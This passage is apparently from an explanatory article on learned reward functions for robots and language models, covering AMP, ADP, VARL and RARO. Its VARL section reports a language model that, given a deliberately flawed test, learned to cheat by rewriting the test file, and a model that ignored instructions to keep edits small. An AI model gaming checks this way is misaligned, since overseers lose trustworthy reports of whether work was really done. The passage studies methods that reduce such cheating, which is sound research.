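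Broad coverage causes a different problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's conversion step evaluates these rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. The step pairs states at random, so some pairs are jumps that no robot could make and that the network was never trained to score. This objection is serious if the reward will be used only in the original environment, but if the dynamics may change, some of those jumps could become possible.

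EPIC also needs a true reward to compare with, which usually exists only in benchmarks. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger clusters, where several methods produced similar rewards. This works only if the methods don't share a mistake, and discriminators trained on the same recordings could all rely on the same irrelevant detail, such as a lamp in the background.

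### A task reward plus a style reward

A designer doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of reward. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, trained simulated characters to perform tasks while moving like recorded actors. At each step, the character receives

r = 0.5 × r_task + 0.5 × r_style

The designer writes r_task, for example a reward for moving in a given direction at a given speed. A discriminator supplies r_style by comparing the character's transitions with motion recordings. The discriminator's input covers the joints, pelvis, hands and feet, but not the target direction or speed, so it can't detect whether the character is doing the task.

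This discriminator produces a score d, not a probability. Training pushes d towards 1 on the recordings and −1 on the character's own motion, using squared errors, and the style reward is

r_style = max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (d − 1)²)

The ideal d is 2D − 1, where D is the usual probability that a transition came from the expert, so the ideal style reward is 1 − (1 − D)². This reward is 0 for movements that never occur in the recordings, 0.75 when the character's movements match the recordings, and at most 1. Because it is bounded, it is much easier to weigh against a task reward than the unbounded log-ratio.

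The two rewards work well together when the recordings contain the movements the task needs. In one task, the character had to follow target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. With 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, it achieved 0.90 of the highest possible task return and changed gait as the target speed changed. With walking clips only, it achieved 0.46, because it kept walking when it needed to run. With running clips only, it achieved 0.63, because it couldn't move slowly enough.

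The weights can settle such a conflict. Suppose the task and style rewards each have a weight of 0.5, and the target speed calls for running, so walking earns only 0.3 of the task reward. A character that walks like the recordings earns a style reward of 0.75, for a total of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.525 per step. A character that runs gets the full task reward but no style reward, for a total of 0.5, so walking is better. With weights of 0.6 for the task and 0.4 for style, walking would earn 0.48 and running 0.60. The character would run, and the recordings would have no influence on how it ran.

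The task reward can also lead a character to combine movements that no recording shows together. Trained on separate clips of walking and punching, a character learned to walk up to a target and hit it. However, Peng and colleagues warn of mode collapse, where a character trained on many different clips may imitate only a few of them, even if others would suit the task better.

A hand-designed tracking reward compares the character's pose with a particular moment of one recording. Characters trained with it followed the recording more closely than those trained with the style reward alone for 18 of 20 movements. For walking, the average error was 1.8 centimetres with the tracking reward and 3.0 centimetres with the style reward. On a front flip, the character with the style reward often shuffled forwards to avoid falling. But with a tracking reward, a designer must choose which recording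 the character should follow at each moment, which becomes difficult with dozens of clips.

Designing a discriminator also takes judgement. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from its input, a character that was supposed to roll tended to lie on the ground in a fixed pose.

### Helping a humanoid recover from pushes

In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to a humanoid robot's balance. The total reward combines a task reward, a discriminator reward and regularisation terms. The discriminator receives physical quantities rather than poses. These cover eight time steps and include the velocity of the robot's centre of mass, its angular momentum, the forces under its feet and which feet are touching the ground.

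An optimiser, not a person, produced the reference movements. It used a simplified model of the robot and minimised a hand-written penalty for missing the commanded speed, rotating too much and using large contact forces. The discriminator thus transfers a hand-specified objective from the simplified model to the full robot.

The researchers pushed the simulated robot from four directions, changing its velocity by 3 metres per second each time:

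| Reward | Stayed up | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 5.5% | 10.5 s |
| Task reward and a fixed matching formula | 14.1% | 9.7 s |
| Task reward and AMP | 73.4% | 4.8 s |
| Task reward and ADP | 91.4% | 2.5 s |

The fixed formula used the same reference data and physical quantities as ADP, but rewarded the robot for being close to the average of each type of movement. Lee and colleagues conclude that matching a whole distribution gives a better signal than matching individual points. That seems right for this formula, but it was probably a poor one. Each foot is on the ground for only part of a stride, so in the average the feet are always partly on the ground, which no real step resembles. Rewarding closeness to the nearest reference movement might have worked much better.

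ADP's success also depended on careful design choices. Without information about which feet were touching the ground, the robot stayed up in only 30.5 percent of trials, far less often than with AMP. With 16 time steps instead of eight, it stayed up in 33.6 percent. Lee and colleagues also pushed a real robot as a demonstration, but did not measure success rates.

### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

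Language models often train on *verifiable rewards*, for which a program checks each answer, for example by running tests on a piece of code. *Right in the Right Way* combines such a check with a discriminator, in a method called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning):

r = D if the answer passes the check, and 0 otherwise

On bug fixing, VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, and its edits were about as small as those of human programmers. A model trained only on the tests was about as accurate, but it rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. Training with the discriminator alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy, because the demonstrations show how large an edit should be, while its correctness depends on what happens when the program runs.

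For stories, another language model served as the check by judging whether each story was better than a human one. VARL raised the share judged better from 2 to 22 percent. Training on the judge alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of human stories.

In the third task, the model had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in code, but the check was deliberately flawed, so the model could also pass by rewriting the test file. With the check as the only reward, it learned to cheat, and cheating stayed above 96 percent even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. With VARL, cheating fell to 1 percent, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20 to 60 percent. Exact imitation would have left more cheating, because about 10 percent of the demonstrations also cheated. The researchers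 caution that VARL won't always prevent such behaviour.

Multiplying the rewards was important here. Suppose 80 percent of the model's passing answers cheat, compared with 10 percent of the demonstrations. An ideal discriminator then gives cheating answers D = 0.11 and honest ones D = 0.82. If honest attempts succeed 20 percent of the time, they earn 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.16 on average, more than the 0.11 for cheating. If the rewards are added instead, and failed honest attempts also get 0.82 from the discriminator, cheating earns 1.11 and honest attempts average 1.02. In the experiments, adding and multiplying worked about equally well for bug fixing but gave very different results on the puzzles.

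The log-ratio reward would not work in this product because it can be negative. A correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the 0 for a wrong answer. The researchers use D instead because it always lies between 0 and 1. They show that with an ideal discriminator, the average of D falls as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence grows. But by the argument used for FAIRL, a small policy step with D held fixed reduces a different divergence, the KL divergence from the expert to the average of expert and agent. Both divergences are zero only when expert and agent match.

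### Expert answers without a verifier

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, removed the check altogether. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic receives the question, an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks the answer it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

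The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer instead. If the critic declares a tie, both get a partial reward. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, it does best to pick an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55 percent. Ties matter most when the policy is as good as the expert, because a critic that had to choose would then be guessing, and the policy's rewards would be mostly noise.

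The table shows accuracy on two mathematical tasks, and how often a judge preferred the model's poem to the expert's. Countdown, a number puzzle, used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other tasks used one with 7 billion:

| Training | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
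| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO performed nearly as well as training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an answer takes only simple arithmetic. The gap was larger on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. On poetry, which has no verifier, RARO's win rate was about four times that of fine-tuning.

In *Right in the Right Way*, by contrast, the discriminator alone barely improved accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles. One likely reason is that it judged each answer by itself and without written reasoning. RARO's critic can work through the problem and sees the expert's answer alongside the other one, which probably gives it a partial answer key. Cai and colleagues' tests support this explanation. On DeepMath with the smaller model, RARO scored 41.3 percent. Its score dropped to 35.9 percent when the critic couldn't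 reason and to 36.9 percent when it judged answers singly, close to the 35.7 percent from fine-tuning.

The critic is also useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament raised the smaller model's accuracy on DeepMath to 53.6 percent.

Training without a verifier has drawbacks. On Countdown, RARO needed more training to reach a given accuracy, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its rewards are useful. On poetry, the rewards oscillated during training. The critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and although it writes out its reasons, Cai and colleagues found it hard to extract a stable set of criteria from them. A verifier for Countdown can be a few lines of code that apply the same test throughout.
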